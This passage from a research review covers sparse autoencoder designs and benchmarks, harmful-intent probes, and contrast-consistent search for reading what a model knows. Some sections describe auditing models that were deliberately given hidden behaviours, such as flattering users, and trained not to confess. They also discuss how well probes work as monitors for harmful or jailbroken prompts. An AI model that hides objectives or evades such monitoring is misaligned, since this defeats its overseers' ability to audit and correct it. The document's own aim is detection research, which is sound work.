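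### Tests by other teams in 2026

Two teams included Matryoshka autoencoders as a comparison when they proposed designs of their own. Both used GPT-2 small, and their results differ.

Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026), in *Tree SAE*, found that with 32 to 80 active latents, Matryoshka autoencoders clearly beat TopK on absorption and splitting. Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, allowed 120 active latents and worked at a different layer. On their first-letter test, BatchTopK was the best of the existing designs, with 21.4% absorption, so the Matryoshka loss gave no advantage. It helped a little on a second test, which used ten families of concepts such as weekdays, countries and colours. The average absorption score on that test was 46.4% for Matryoshka and 55.2% for BatchTopK. The number of active latents may explain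 part of the disagreement, since absorption is less common when more latents can fire.

Matryoshka autoencoders therefore partly delivered the promised fix for absorption. Absorption shrank about tenfold on a test that predated the design. One independent team confirmed this, but another found little or no improvement. However, hedging became worse.

**Tree autoencoders** assign each specific latent a parent and let it fire only when the parent fires, so a parent always fires when one of its children does. Cao and colleagues argue that this condition alone does not ensure that the child's concept is a specific case of the parent's. In one of their autoencoders, a latent for time words such as "today" and "morning" also fired weakly whenever a latent for "Republican" and "Democrat" did. They therefore also train the parent and child to reconstruct the activations jointly, as in the Matryoshka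 loss.

The resulting autoencoder did about as well as Matryoshka on absorption and splitting, and better with small dictionaries. It also reconstructed activations more accurately and found many more genuine parent-child pairs, although by a measure the team devised itself. But it had many dead latents, a problem that earlier designs had partly fixed. The same comparison included an autoencoder based on matching pursuit, an algorithm that picks latents one after another. It had recovered hierarchies well on artificial data, but on GPT-2 it did worse than plain TopK on both absorption and splitting.

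**Subspace-aware autoencoders** start from a different explanation of splitting, which is that some concepts seem to need more than one direction. In Mistral-7B, for example, the activations for the twelve months form a ring, which no single direction can describe. Dalili and Mahdavi prove that if a concept occupies d dimensions and the autoencoder can use only k < d latents for it, the number of latents needed grows at least in proportion to (1/ε)^((d−k)/k), where ε is the permitted error. For a ring (d = 2) with one active latent (k = 1), halving the error takes at least twice as many latents. A flat autoencoder therefore has to divide the ring among separate latents, and the Matryoshka loss does not address this.

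Their design replaces single latents with groups of six directions that switch on and off together. On GPT-2, it reduced first-letter absorption to 8.7%, compared with 21.4% for BatchTopK. The average score on concept families fell to 23.9%, but that test favours the groups because it compares all six directions with single latents in the other designs. Reconstruction was worse. The loss-recovered score was 98.7%, compared with 99.7% for BatchTopK, so the damage to the model's predictions was about four times as great. Automatically written explanations also predicted the groups' behaviour less accurately, scoring 83.2%, compared with 86.3% to 88.4% for ordinary latents.

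### Artificial data and the theory of merging

*HiPACE* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) uses "absorption" differently, to mean the collapse of several specific concepts into one latent for their category. Suppose k fruits are active at once, each consisting of a shared "fruit" direction plus its own part of length α, and each active latent adds λ to the loss. Separate latents for the fruits add λk and leave no error. A single "fruit" latent adds only λ but leaves an error of α²k. The two totals are equal when λ = α²k/(k − 1), and above that threshold the specific concepts disappear. With two fruits and α = 0.5, the threshold is 0.5.

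Under an extra assumption, the same analysis gives a threshold of α² for a Matryoshka autoencoder, or 0.25 in this example. Keeping the general concept would then make it easier to lose the specific ones. This doesn't contradict the Gemma results, which measured holes in general latents, but fewer such holes can come with more absorption in the other sense, where specific concepts are lost.

The formula matched a synthetic check in all 30 settings, but the check compared the same two strategies as the formula, so it mostly confirmed the algebra. Autoencoders trained on artificial data came close to the predicted point in 12 of 16 settings. For a real model, Pythia-160m, the team committed in advance to a measure that should have shown a correlation of −0.6 or lower, but the result was +0.41. They then developed a new measure on one set of word families, froze it and applied it to families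 they had not used, where the correlation was −0.61 at one layer and −0.91 at another. Testing on unused families makes this more convincing than most revisions made after a failed prediction, but the result covers only one small model.

Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, used only artificial data, following an experiment that the mathematician Lionel Levine had specified as an open problem. The data had 256 true features packed into 64 dimensions, with some features occurring only when a "parent" feature did. Plascencia tested when a standard L1 autoencoder would recover the true features and when it would merge them. None of the 200 training runs recovered the full dictionary, which required a separate latent matching each true feature with a cosine similarity of at least 0.95, and no latent met the definition of a merger.

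The autoencoders still reconstructed the data almost perfectly. They did it with 10 to 28 times as many active latents as there were active features, and few of the latents pointed along any true feature. Doubling the training time changed almost nothing. A further 3,300 runs, with a more usual training procedure and all the planned settings, also produced no recoveries and no mergers. (A third of those runs had only 128 latents and could not have recovered 256 features.)

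These were plain L1 autoencoders trained on unusually crowded data, so the result is weak evidence of how often Gemma's concepts merge. It does show that good reconstruction is not evidence that an autoencoder has found the right features. Plascencia did not train Matryoshka or tree autoencoders on the same data, but notes that testing these newer designs would take little compute, since the 3,300 extra runs took 29.5 hours of GPU time in total.

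## Did better autoencoders become more useful than simpler tools?

Supporters of new autoencoder designs promised that a design would reduce a specific fault and that autoencoders would then be useful for real tasks. A team can keep the first promise without getting closer to the second, as a March 2025 Google DeepMind post shows. Smith and colleagues tried to reduce the number of latents that fire too often in JumpReLU autoencoders by adding a penalty that grows with the square of how often a latent fires. Latents that fired on more than about a tenth of tokens largely disappeared, and reconstruction got only slightly worse, though the team wasn't sure the change made the autoencoder better overall. In the same post, they reported that autoencoders had performed worse than a linear probe on the practical task the team cared about.

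### Detecting harmful requests

The team wanted a task that people outside interpretability research would recognise as useful, so they chose detecting harmful intent in prompts to Gemma 2 9B, a Google chat model. A prompt counted as harmful if the user asked for something harmful, whether or not the model refused.

The training data had about 4,000 prompts, with harmful requests from one public collection and harmless ones from another. The team added jailbreaks to some of the harmful requests and made some harmless by adding an instruction that changed the task, such as asking how many words the request contained. The 3,850 test prompts came from other collections, with jailbreaks and task-changing instructions that were not in the training data.

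The team expected autoencoders to do well on the unfamiliar prompts. An ordinary probe can use every activation, so it can pick up accidental patterns in its training data. A probe restricted to a few meaningful latents should pick up fewer of them.

They measured success with AUC, the chance that a probe gives a random harmful prompt a higher score than a random harmless one (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). The linear probe scored 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts. Probes on five or more latents were nearly perfect on prompts like the training ones but got worse on the unfamiliar prompts, the opposite of what the team had predicted.

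The autoencoders came from Gemma Scope and used the JumpReLU design. Their training data included ordinary text formatted as user prompts but no real conversations. The team used conversations both to train new autoencoders and to train the existing ones further. Both methods helped by a similar amount, closing about half the gap. Adding the probe's own training prompts to the data made no significant difference.

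The gap remains partly because autoencoders lose information. When the team trained a linear probe on the reconstructed activations instead of the real ones, its AUC barely changed on familiar prompts but fell by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones. After chat training, the drop on unfamiliar prompts was still 0.039.

Autoencoders did help the team find a flaw in its training data. One of the best latents for telling the two training collections apart seemed to respond to question marks, and the team realised that only the harmless collection contained questions. They cleaned the data, which presumably helped the linear probe too, so the result understates what autoencoders contributed. However, Kantamneni and colleagues found similar flaws in other datasets by looking at the texts on which a linear probe scored highest.

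Sam Marks, an Anthropic researcher, raised the familiar objection that even a perfect autoencoder might do worse than a probe here. One of the DeepMind researchers answered that a small gap would have been fine, but that a large one suggested the autoencoders had missed the right concepts. The team also had several other failures in mind when it gave autoencoder research a lower priority.

Linear probes also have limits. AUC measures how well a probe ranks prompts, but using the probe as a monitor requires choosing a cut-off. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) gives the example of a deployed classifier with an AUC of 0.94 that caught only 30% of harmful prompts when the cut-off allowed 1% false alarms. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026), probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts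 that merely sounded harmful. So there is room for a better tool, but it would have to compete with a method that needed only 100 labelled examples of each kind in the first paper.

### A test on 113 datasets

Harmful intent could have been an unrepresentative task. Kantamneni and colleagues tested 113 yes-or-no tasks, from spotting front-page headlines to judging grammar. They used JumpReLU autoencoders for Gemma-2-9B and TopK autoencoders for Meta's Llama-3.1-8B.

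The team imitated a practitioner who picks whichever probing method does best on validation data, then applies it to fresh test data. They did this once with five ordinary methods and once with autoencoder probes added. With plenty of balanced data, the autoencoder probe did best on validation data for 14 of the 113 tasks, but adding it as an option slightly lowered the average test score. It brought no average gain when training data was scarce or when one answer was rare. When the team deliberately corrupted some labels, a plain linear probe did at least as well.

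Autoencoder probes also often did worse than linear probes when the test data differed from the training data. One latent recognised the phrase "living room" with an AUC of 0.99 in English. When the team translated the prompts into French, its AUC fell to 0.64 because it did not fire on the French phrase. Its label, "mentions of living rooms", did not indicate this limitation.

The team then compared eight designs on Gemma-2-2B, from the original ReLU autoencoder of October 2023 to the Matryoshka design of December 2024. Newer designs did slightly better, but the improvement was much smaller than the spread in the data. These autoencoders had only 16,000 latents, and differences between designs tend to be clearer in larger ones, so the test could have missed a modest gain. But a modest gain would not have made the autoencoders more useful than linear probes on probing tasks.

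### Steering a model

Steering means changing a model's activations while it writes, so that its answers include some concept. In principle, autoencoders suit this well, because each latent comes with a direction in which to change the activations. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested steering with 500 concepts at each of four places in two Gemma 2 chat models. The concepts came from the published labels of Gemma Scope's JumpReLU latents. A language model gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a zero on any of them meant zero overall.

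They also tested concept detection, which needs no steering. These are the averages for some of the methods.

| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | – | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | – | 0.615 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | – |
| Autoencoder latent, chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
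| Autoencoder latent, chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |

Difference in means is a very simple method that averages the activations on texts containing the concept and subtracts the average on texts without it. It beat the autoencoders at both detection and steering. Linear probes did very well at detection but were worse than autoencoders at steering.

The last two rows show that bad latent labels caused most of the failure at detection. An automatic pipeline had written the labels, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that it favours shallow concepts tied to particular words. When they used labelled examples to pick the latent, detection improved greatly. But anyone with labelled examples can also train a linear probe, and the probe still did better. Choosing latents this way did not help steering.

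In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) offered what they call a partial rebuttal. They labelled Gemma Scope latents by checking which ones fired on posts with a given tag on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. They filtered out rare tags and latents that seemed to have little effect on the model's output, kept the 50 best matches per site, and tuned the steering strength for each latent. On several sites, steering worked about as well as LoRA had in the *AxBench* tests, but still less well than prompting.

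The comparison with LoRA is uneven because Jørgensen and Hansen reused its published score instead of rerunning it on their own concepts. Prompting also scored better on their concepts than on the old ones, which suggests that theirs were easier. Still, the improvement is large enough that the original results probably understated how well autoencoders could perform. The improvement came from better labels and a careful choice of latents, not from a new design, since these were JumpReLU autoencoders from the same collection.

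### What the benchmarks reward

Most papers on autoencoder designs measure progress by how well an autoencoder reconstructs activations with a given number of active latents. This is an easily measured proxy that researchers hope tracks usefulness. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) tested whether it does by running eight evaluations on more than 200 autoencoders of seven designs. The last column of the table covers autoencoders for Gemma-2-2B with 65,000 latents, of which roughly 40 to 200 are active at a time.

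| Evaluation | What it measures | Matryoshka best? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Loss recovered | How well the model predicts text when the reconstruction replaces its activations | No |
| Automated interpretability | How well a written description of a latent predicts where it fires | No |
| Sparse probing | How well a few latents identify a known concept | Yes |
| Feature absorption | How often general latents miss first letters they should detect | Yes |
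| RAVEL | Whether editing latents can change one fact (Paris's country) and spare another (its language) | Yes |
| Unlearning | Whether suppressing latents removes hazardous biology knowledge and spares other knowledge | No |
| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | Whether zeroing the gender latents repairs a biased profession classifier | Yes |
| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Whether zeroing one category's latents harms only that category's classifier | Yes |

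Autoencoders that reconstructed better did not reliably do better on other evaluations. Matryoshka autoencoders were worse than TopK and BatchTopK at reconstruction but won five of the other evaluations. Gated autoencoders recovered more loss than a design called p-annealing but showed more absorption. The old ReLU design was the worst at recovering loss, but with more than 200 active latents it was the best at recognising a concept from a single latent.

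Scale was no more dependable. As in earlier studies, larger dictionaries reconstructed better, but only the Matryoshka design also got better at separating concepts. But its lead on SCR did not appear on Pythia-160M, a much smaller model. Karvonen and colleagues suspect that such a small model doesn't represent concepts such as professions well enough for the test to work.

These are improvements over other autoencoders. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that simpler methods beat autoencoders on several of the tasks. On RAVEL, a method trained with labels for this task scored 0.87, while a Gemma Scope autoencoder scored 0.71 in later tests by Chanin (*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, 2026).

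Chanin, who also worked on *SAEBench*, later tested the benchmark and concluded that nobody should use two of its metrics, SCR and TPP, to evaluate autoencoders. When the test zeroed 500 latents, both scores fell as training went on, as if an untrained autoencoder were better than a trained one. On artificial data with known features, SCR gave better autoencoders lower scores when it zeroed many latents. Rerunning TPP on the same autoencoder with a new random seed could also change the score considerably, and the typical variation was 23% of the score when the test zeroed 50 latents.

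Bussmann and colleagues had reported clear wins for Matryoshka on SCR and TPP, the same two concept-erasure tests. Random noise is unlikely to explain the SCR win, because SCR scores vary by only 3% to 6% between runs and Matryoshka led by 30% to 40%. But a consistent lead is weak evidence when the test can reward worse autoencoders. The remaining evidence is Matryoshka's wins on absorption, RAVEL and sparse probing, though all the designs had similar sparse-probing scores.

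Chanin also trained four Matryoshka variants that differed only in their number of levels, each from three random starting points. Only seven of 34 measures reliably distinguished the variants, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. Developers therefore have little way of knowing whether a small design change made an autoencoder more useful. The most dependable measure of usefulness was a version of sparse probing that uses the 113 datasets from Kantamneni's study.

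In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) found that automatic explanations of latents often scored about as well on language models with random weights as on trained ones. Karvonen and colleagues repeated the comparison with their own evaluations and found that sparse probing scores, unlike explanation scores, were clearly higher for the trained model.

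Korznikov and colleagues kept the language model unchanged and made part of the autoencoder random. In one version they fixed the latents' directions at random values, and in another they let each direction move only a limited distance from its random start. These autoencoders nearly matched fully trained ones on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), sparse probing (0.69 against 0.72) and RAVEL (0.73 against 0.72). The second version is less random than it sounds, because its directions only had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting points, which allows a similarity of about 0.6 with a learned direction. Even so, a benchmark that barely separates such an autoencoder from a normal one can't show that a new design has found better concepts.

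On the same team's artificial data, the older TopK design recovered 43% of the true features, while BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka autoencoders recovered at most 9%.

### Finding problems nobody has labelled

Unlike linear probes, autoencoders need no labelled examples, so their best chance of being useful may be in finding or removing things that nobody has labelled. Marks thought most of the value of interpretability lay in cases where researchers know what to look for but can't collect data that isolates it. SCR automates one of Marks's earlier projects, in which people picked out the gender latents by hand, without examples labelled by gender. Someone later found that deleting gendered words from the text also worked well. Marks took this to mean that the task had been too easy, but still thought the general argument held.

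Autoencoders have beaten baselines in some cases. They were better than the alternatives at stopping a model from writing regular expressions (patterns for searching text) when labelled data was scarce. Smith and colleagues considered this a niche case with a simple concept. They were more hopeful about using autoencoders to investigate puzzling behaviour in models, but said that if autoencoders were a big step forward, the few successes with clear baselines should have been easier to find. They had the same doubt about close relatives such as transcoders and crosscoders. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) describes crosscoders as autoencoders that learn one set of latents for several layers or models, so that researchers can compare those layers or models.

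The most natural test of discovery is an audit, in which researchers give a model a hidden objective and auditors try to find it using autoencoders, searches of the training data and conversations with the model. In the auditing game that Marks helped to run, semantic search, which finds training data by meaning, was a good baseline. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or opposing AI regulation, and gave an AI investigator various tools for finding them. The most effective tools used other language models to write varied prompts for the model under investigation, which requires no access to its activations.

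It is still unclear whether better autoencoders will prove useful for discovery. Semantic search needs the training data, which outside auditors rarely have, and prompting might fail on a model that hides its behaviour well. Sheshadri and colleagues found that audits got harder when developers had trained a model more thoroughly not to confess. Researchers had deliberately planted the behaviours in those models, and flaws that arise by accident in a commercial model may be easier or harder to find.

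## Why did contrast-consistent search fail to find what a model knows?

A model trained not to confess is hard to audit by asking it questions. An auditor would rather read from its activations which statements it represents as true, and compare those with what it writes. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Collin Burns and three colleagues tried to make this possible with contrast-consistent search (CCS).

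Burns and colleagues wanted a method that needed no labels, because labels record what people think is true. A model that learns from people's text or ratings can pick up their mistakes. They argued that these errors come from the training objective, so larger models alone would probably not fix them. A year later, Farquhar and colleagues made the same kind of argument against CCS.

### Contrast pairs and the loss

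CCS works in four steps.

1. Take a yes-no question, such as "Are cats mammals?", and write it out twice, once ending in "Yes" (x⁺) and once in "No" (x⁻). One of these texts is true and the other false. Together they form a contrast pair.
2. Run both texts through the model and record the activations.
3. Normalise the activations. Subtract the average over all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and do the same for the "No" texts. Without this step, the biggest difference between the two would be the last word.
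4. Train a linear probe that turns each text's activations into a probability of being true, p⁺ for the "Yes" text and p⁻ for the "No" text.

Training minimises this loss, averaged over all the questions:

L = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first part, the consistency term, is zero when the two probabilities sum to one. A probe that always output 0.5 would also make this term zero, so the second part, the confidence term, favours probes that push one of the two probabilities towards zero. A pair scored (0.5, 0.5) has a loss of 0 + 0.5² = 0.25, while a pair scored (0.9, 0.1) has a loss of 0 + 0.1² = 0.01.

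CCS answers a question by averaging p⁺ and 1 − p⁻ and predicting yes if the result is above 0.5. The loss doesn't determine which of the two resulting groups is the true one, so the team tried both labelings and kept the more accurate one.

Burns and colleagues assumed that few other features inside a language model behave like truth under negation. Their normalisation step also relies on an assumption. As *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out, CCS removes the most prominent difference between the two texts and assumes that the next most prominent one is knowledge.

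### The original results

The team tested six models on ten datasets, including film reviews, news topics and questions about a passage. These are the average accuracies, leaving out one model that had already been trained on most of the datasets.

| Method | Needs labels? | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Asking the model, adjusted so that both answers come up equally often | No | 67.2% |
| CCS | No | 71.2% |
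| Principal component analysis of the contrast pairs | No | 70.1% |
| Linear probe trained on the correct answers | Yes | 83.7% |

The result for UnifiedQA, a question-answering model, was more striking. When the team put wrongly answered questions before each prompt, the model's own accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, but CCS went from 82.1% to 83.8%. CCS seemed to recover right answers that the model no longer gave. However, most of the other models were not misled, and correctly answered questions had a similar effect to wrong ones, so the unfamiliar format may have caused the drop. The team had no way to test CCS on a model that was lying.

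### Two theorems about the loss

Farquhar and colleagues prove in two theorems that this loss does not single out truth. The first concerns any yes-or-no property h of the questions, such as whether a question has an even number of letters. If a probe outputs p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h, the two always sum to one, so the consistency term is zero. One of them is always 0, so the confidence term is zero too. The probe therefore has the lowest possible loss, and its answer to every question is h.

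Real probes never output exactly 0 or 1, so the second theorem starts from any probe and any list of answers g. The proof replaces both of the probe's scores with one minus their value wherever the probe disagrees with g. The changed probe gives exactly the answers in g and has the same loss. For example, a pair scored (0.9, 0.1) becomes (0.1, 0.9), and both have a loss of 0.01. Any subset of the answers can be flipped this way, so the 600 training questions in most of the original datasets allow 2⁶⁰⁰ sets of answers with the same loss.

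The second theorem requires a small correction to the loss, because the original confidence term rewards scores near 0 but not scores near 1. Under the original loss, the pair (p⁺, p⁻) = (0.8, 0.1) has a loss of 0.02, while its flipped version (0.2, 0.9) has a loss of 0.05. Farquhar and colleagues saw no reason for this bias and made the term symmetric by taking the smallest of p⁺, p⁻, 1 − p⁺ and 1 − p⁻. Both pairs then have a loss of 0.02.

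The theorems show that these other probes exist, but not that a linear probe can express all of them or that training will find them. In practice, the result depends on which directions in the activations are easiest to find, and truth may not be among them.

### What the probes found instead

To see what training does find, Farquhar and colleagues changed the prompts and trained each kind of probe from 50 random starting points. They used three models: Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter Google DeepMind model; T5-11B, which the original paper also used; and T5-FLAN-XXL, a version of T5-11B trained to follow instructions.

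The team added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of film reviews that the probe was supposed to classify as positive or negative. On Chinchilla, CCS then did no better than chance at classifying the reviews, and many of the probes instead learned to tell the two words apart with 100% accuracy.

Both texts in a pair end in the same word, so a probe that detected only "Banana" would give them the same score and break the consistency rule. To get a low loss, the probe has to give a high score to "positive" followed by "Banana" and to "negative" followed by "Shed". Chinchilla's activations evidently contain a direction for this combination. Normalisation removes what all the "positive" texts have in common, but it does not remove this combination.

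The effect of the extra words varied by dataset and model. On a dataset about topics, Chinchilla's probes often still found the right answer, and T5-FLAN-XXL was less affected.

Real data is unlikely to end in "Banana", so the next prompt introduced Alice, an expert on film reviews whom everyone copies. It gave her opinion of each review, chosen at random. CCS and the other unsupervised methods predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. T5-FLAN-XXL showed the same pattern once the prompt repeated her opinion several times. Probes trained on the correct answers still worked well, so the models did represent the review's sentiment. The team pointed out that the unsupervised probes may not have been tracking Alice's beliefs. They could have got the same result by checking whether the word "positive" or "negative" in her opinion matched the one at the end of the prompt.

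In one experiment, the task was to choose the topic of a text. The prompt included worked examples in which Alice, an anti-capitalist, gives the wrong answer whenever the topic is a company, but it did not say what she thought of the final text. On Chinchilla, almost half the CCS probes gave Alice's wrong answer for companies while doing well on other topics. This experiment comes closest to the real worry, that a probe might report the beliefs of somebody the model is imitating, but its evidence is the weakest, because the other unsupervised methods stayed accurate on Chinchilla and T5-FLAN-XXL was unaffected.

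The last change was to the prompt's instructions, and it added nothing to distract the probe. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, Chinchilla's probes were more accurate when the prompt included an instruction to read each question literally. The pattern was less clear for the other two models. A researcher who wants to find out what a model knows has no principled way to choose between such prompts, because finding the one that scores best requires the correct answers.

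Schouten and Bloem (2025) found the same problem without altering the data, in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*. CCS did little better than guessing on COPA, a commonsense dataset that asks which of two events is the likelier cause or effect of a third. In Meta's Llama-2-7B, the direction that best fitted the contrast pairs tracked whether an answer described something pleasant or unpleasant. The second-best direction gave the correct answer 70% of the time, so the information was there, but pleasantness stood out more.

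The problem also appeared in newer models. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) found that on political statements, CCS with Llama 3.1 8B followed the speaker's political leaning more than the facts, even when prompted about the facts.

The original tests may have hidden another weakness because they all used data in which the two answers were equally common. *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* showed that the method can fail on unbalanced data, and someone without labels can't check the balance. If nearly every correct answer is "Yes", subtracting the average representation of the "Yes" texts also removes much of the information that they are true.

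### How much work does consistency do?

Principal component analysis (PCA), a standard technique more than a century old, finds the direction along which data varies most. Farquhar and colleagues credit Scott Emmons with pointing out that PCA on the differences between the two halves of each pair is about 97% to 98% as effective as CCS in the original experiments. This suggests that CCS's accuracy came mostly from the contrast pairs and little from the new loss. Farquhar's team also found that CCS and PCA gave the same answers more often than two unrelated methods of equal accuracy would.

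PCA does reward something like consistency, because the difference between two scores is largest when they are extreme and opposite. It also does much worse than CCS in some cases, so Emmons's comparison doesn't hold everywhere. When Schouten and Bloem read the activations at the full stop after the answer instead of at the answer itself, PCA scored 51% to 56% on three datasets, while CCS scored 92% to 98%.

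The same study tested each part of the loss separately. On five datasets where CCS works well, probes trained with only the confidence term scored between 81% and 100%, compared with 60% to 70% for probes trained with only the consistency term. The confidence term rewards extreme outputs, which a probe can produce most easily by using directions along which the activations vary widely. The part of the loss that matters most therefore pulls CCS towards whatever is most prominent in the activations.

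Fabien Roger had already questioned some readings of the original paper in *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* (2023). He reran CCS on the models UnifiedQA and GPT-J, using only datasets that a probe trained with labels could solve. Some results favoured the method. For example, a single probe trained on all the datasets did about as well as a separate probe for each, so CCS was finding something that the datasets share.

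However, probes with random weights averaged 75% accuracy on some easy datasets, partly because the evaluation reverses a probe's answers if they score below 50%. Trained probes sometimes had a loss above 0.2 on new questions, which is worse than always answering 0.4. Roger also trained a series of probes, each perpendicular to all the earlier ones, and found more than 20 with similar accuracy. On UnifiedQA, the first probe scored 92% and the second 91%.

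Burns replied in the comments that raising accuracy from 75% to 95% cuts errors by a factor of five, and that the 20 probes might all sort statements into the same two groups. If the groups lie far apart, many different boundaries will separate them. Another of Roger's experiments supports this, because CCS and even probes trained with labels fell to chance after he removed the single direction that connects the average true text to the average false one. So the 20 probes are poor evidence of 20 different truth-like features. The experiments with Alice are better evidence, because her opinion and the correct answer differ on about half the reviews.

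### The prediction about future methods

The original paper listed additional consistency constraints among several "straightforward improvements" to CCS. Changes to the training objective did fix shrinkage in sparse autoencoders and, in some tests, reduced absorption.

A similar repair for CCS would need a property that the model's own knowledge has and its other features lack. More rules of logic can rule out "Banana", since a random word won't obey the rules for "and" and "or". But language models can imitate people, and Farquhar and colleagues expect powerful models to represent the beliefs of many other agents. A sensible character's beliefs are also consistent, so adding rules would not separate them from the model's own. More data would not help either, because the wrong answers satisfy the loss just as well on new questions.

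Burns had suggested that if only a few features in a model resemble truth, researchers could get round this problem by listing them all and picking the right one. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that there would be only a few, because a model can predict internet text better if it represents superstitions and the beliefs of different political groups, cultures and famous people.

They therefore hypothesise in the abstract that problems such as telling a model's knowledge from a simulated character's "will persist for future unsupervised methods". In the introduction, they add that unsupervised methods that rely on some consistency property of knowledge will "likely suffer from similar issues", though perhaps not with exactly the same experimental results. They think even more sophisticated methods are likely to mistake simulations of other entities' knowledge for the model's own. They do expect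 future methods to avoid the most trivial distractions, such as "Banana" and "Shed", so a successor that passed only that test would not refute their prediction.

The theorems apply only to the CCS loss, so they don't prove this prediction. The prediction rests on the argument about simulated characters, which is plausible but has much less experimental support. Levinstein and Herrmann had independently argued in 2023 that consistency alone can't guarantee that a method has found truth. Neither argument shows that labels would solve the problem. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes earlier work that used labels to train probes in settings where a model answers truthfully. This training can't show whether a probe has learned the correct answer or only what the model is about to say.

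The prediction has no deadline, and "likely" allows some exceptions, but an experiment could still count against it. A new method would have to find the correct answers without labels when the prompt contains a character's stated or implied opinion, and do so across different models and prompts.

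## Did the successors to contrast-consistent search do better?

Researchers have proposed several successors to contrast-consistent search (CCS) since 2023. Most aimed to fix a particular weakness, such as unstable results or picking up a salient feature instead of the intended one. Their results help test the prediction by Farquhar and colleagues that future label-free methods would have similar problems.

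### VINC-S

In spring 2023, a team at EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, and elsewhere tried to make CCS more robust. They started from principal component analysis (PCA), which had nearly matched CCS in the original experiments. For any direction in the activations, let u be the score of a pair's "Yes" text and v the score of its "No" text. PCA looks for the direction where u − v varies most, and

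Var(u − v) = Var(u) + Var(v) − 2Cov(u, v)

The two variances correspond to the confidence term in CCS. The covariance part corresponds to the consistency term, because it adds to the total when a high score for "Yes" goes with a low score for "No".

The team's method, VINC-S, weights the variance and covariance parts separately and adds two terms. One favours directions that score paraphrases alike, since rewording a claim doesn't change whether it is true. The other uses trustworthy labels, where some exist, to favour directions that separate the average true statement from the average false one. The full objective is wᵀMw, where M is a matrix calculated from the data and w is a direction of length one. The eigenvector of M with the largest eigenvalue maximises this objective, and standard software finds it directly, whereas CCS can give a different probe for each random starting point.

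The test was harder than the original CCS tests. Quirky Models is a set of 12 tasks with language models trained to make systematic errors when the prompt contains the name "Bob" and to answer truthfully when it contains "Alice". The team trained probes on easy "Alice" questions and tested them on hard "Bob" questions, where the model writes wrong answers but may still represent the right ones. They scored the probes by AUC, where random guessing gets 0.5.

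Averaged over all layers, the best settings of VINC-S scored 0.648. Difference in means, which uses only the labelled term, scored 0.63, and an equal mix of variance and negation consistency scored 0.611. The team chose the best settings by comparing these same scores, so even the small lead may be overstated. Those settings also gave negation consistency, the property CCS is named after, no weight.

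The team called the empirical side of the project "largely unsuccessful". They noted that paraphrase consistency had also failed to help in a separate 2023 study of weak models supervising strong ones. They still thought the idea was worth trying again and more likely to work with future, more capable models, but they didn't say how capable or when. The project therefore did not produce the promised, more robust probe, and whether the idea will work with stronger models is still an open question.

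### Normalising each cluster separately

The method in *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* removes distractions in three steps before any probe is trained. In the "Banana" and "Shed" example, it removes the combination of extra word and answer that ordinary normalisation left behind.

1. Average the activations of the two texts in each pair. One text is true and the other false, so truth should cancel out, while the extra word, which both texts share, remains.
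2. Group the averages with a clustering algorithm. The "Banana" pairs should end up in one cluster and the "Shed" pairs in another.
3. Normalise the "positive" and "negative" texts separately within each cluster. Every "positive" text in the "Banana" cluster contains the same combination of word and answer, so subtracting the cluster's average removes it.

These are the accuracies on Mistral-7B, a small open model. The last column is a probe trained on correct labels.

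| Test | CCS | CCS with clusters | PCA | PCA with clusters | With labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random word at the end | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.51 | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Alice's opinion in the prompt | 0.56 | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.85 |
| Common misconceptions, plain prompt | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.81 |

Clustering helped a lot against random words, and it helped CCS, but not PCA, against Alice's opinion. It did not reduce sensitivity to the prompt. When the prompt attributed the answers to a careful Professor Smith, CCS rose to 0.76 with or without clusters, while the labelled probe stayed at 0.81 throughout. The team concluded that its method does not separate a model's own knowledge from that of a character it simulates, which was the critics' main worry.

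The same study weakens part of the critics' evidence. When the prompt only implied Alice's anti-capitalist views, CCS stayed accurate on all three models the team tested, with or without clustering. Explicit opinions did distract probes on several models, but less than Farquhar and colleagues had reported. Most of the models in the new study were much smaller than Chinchilla, so both results could be right.

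Cluster normalisation later did badly on a more realistic test, in which Canavan and colleagues added a professor's answer, right half the time, to prompts for maths problems. With either CCS or PCA, it was not appreciably more accurate than the original normalisation. It therefore only partly fixed distraction by salient features, and mainly when the distraction was crude.

### Diagnosing the data and the model

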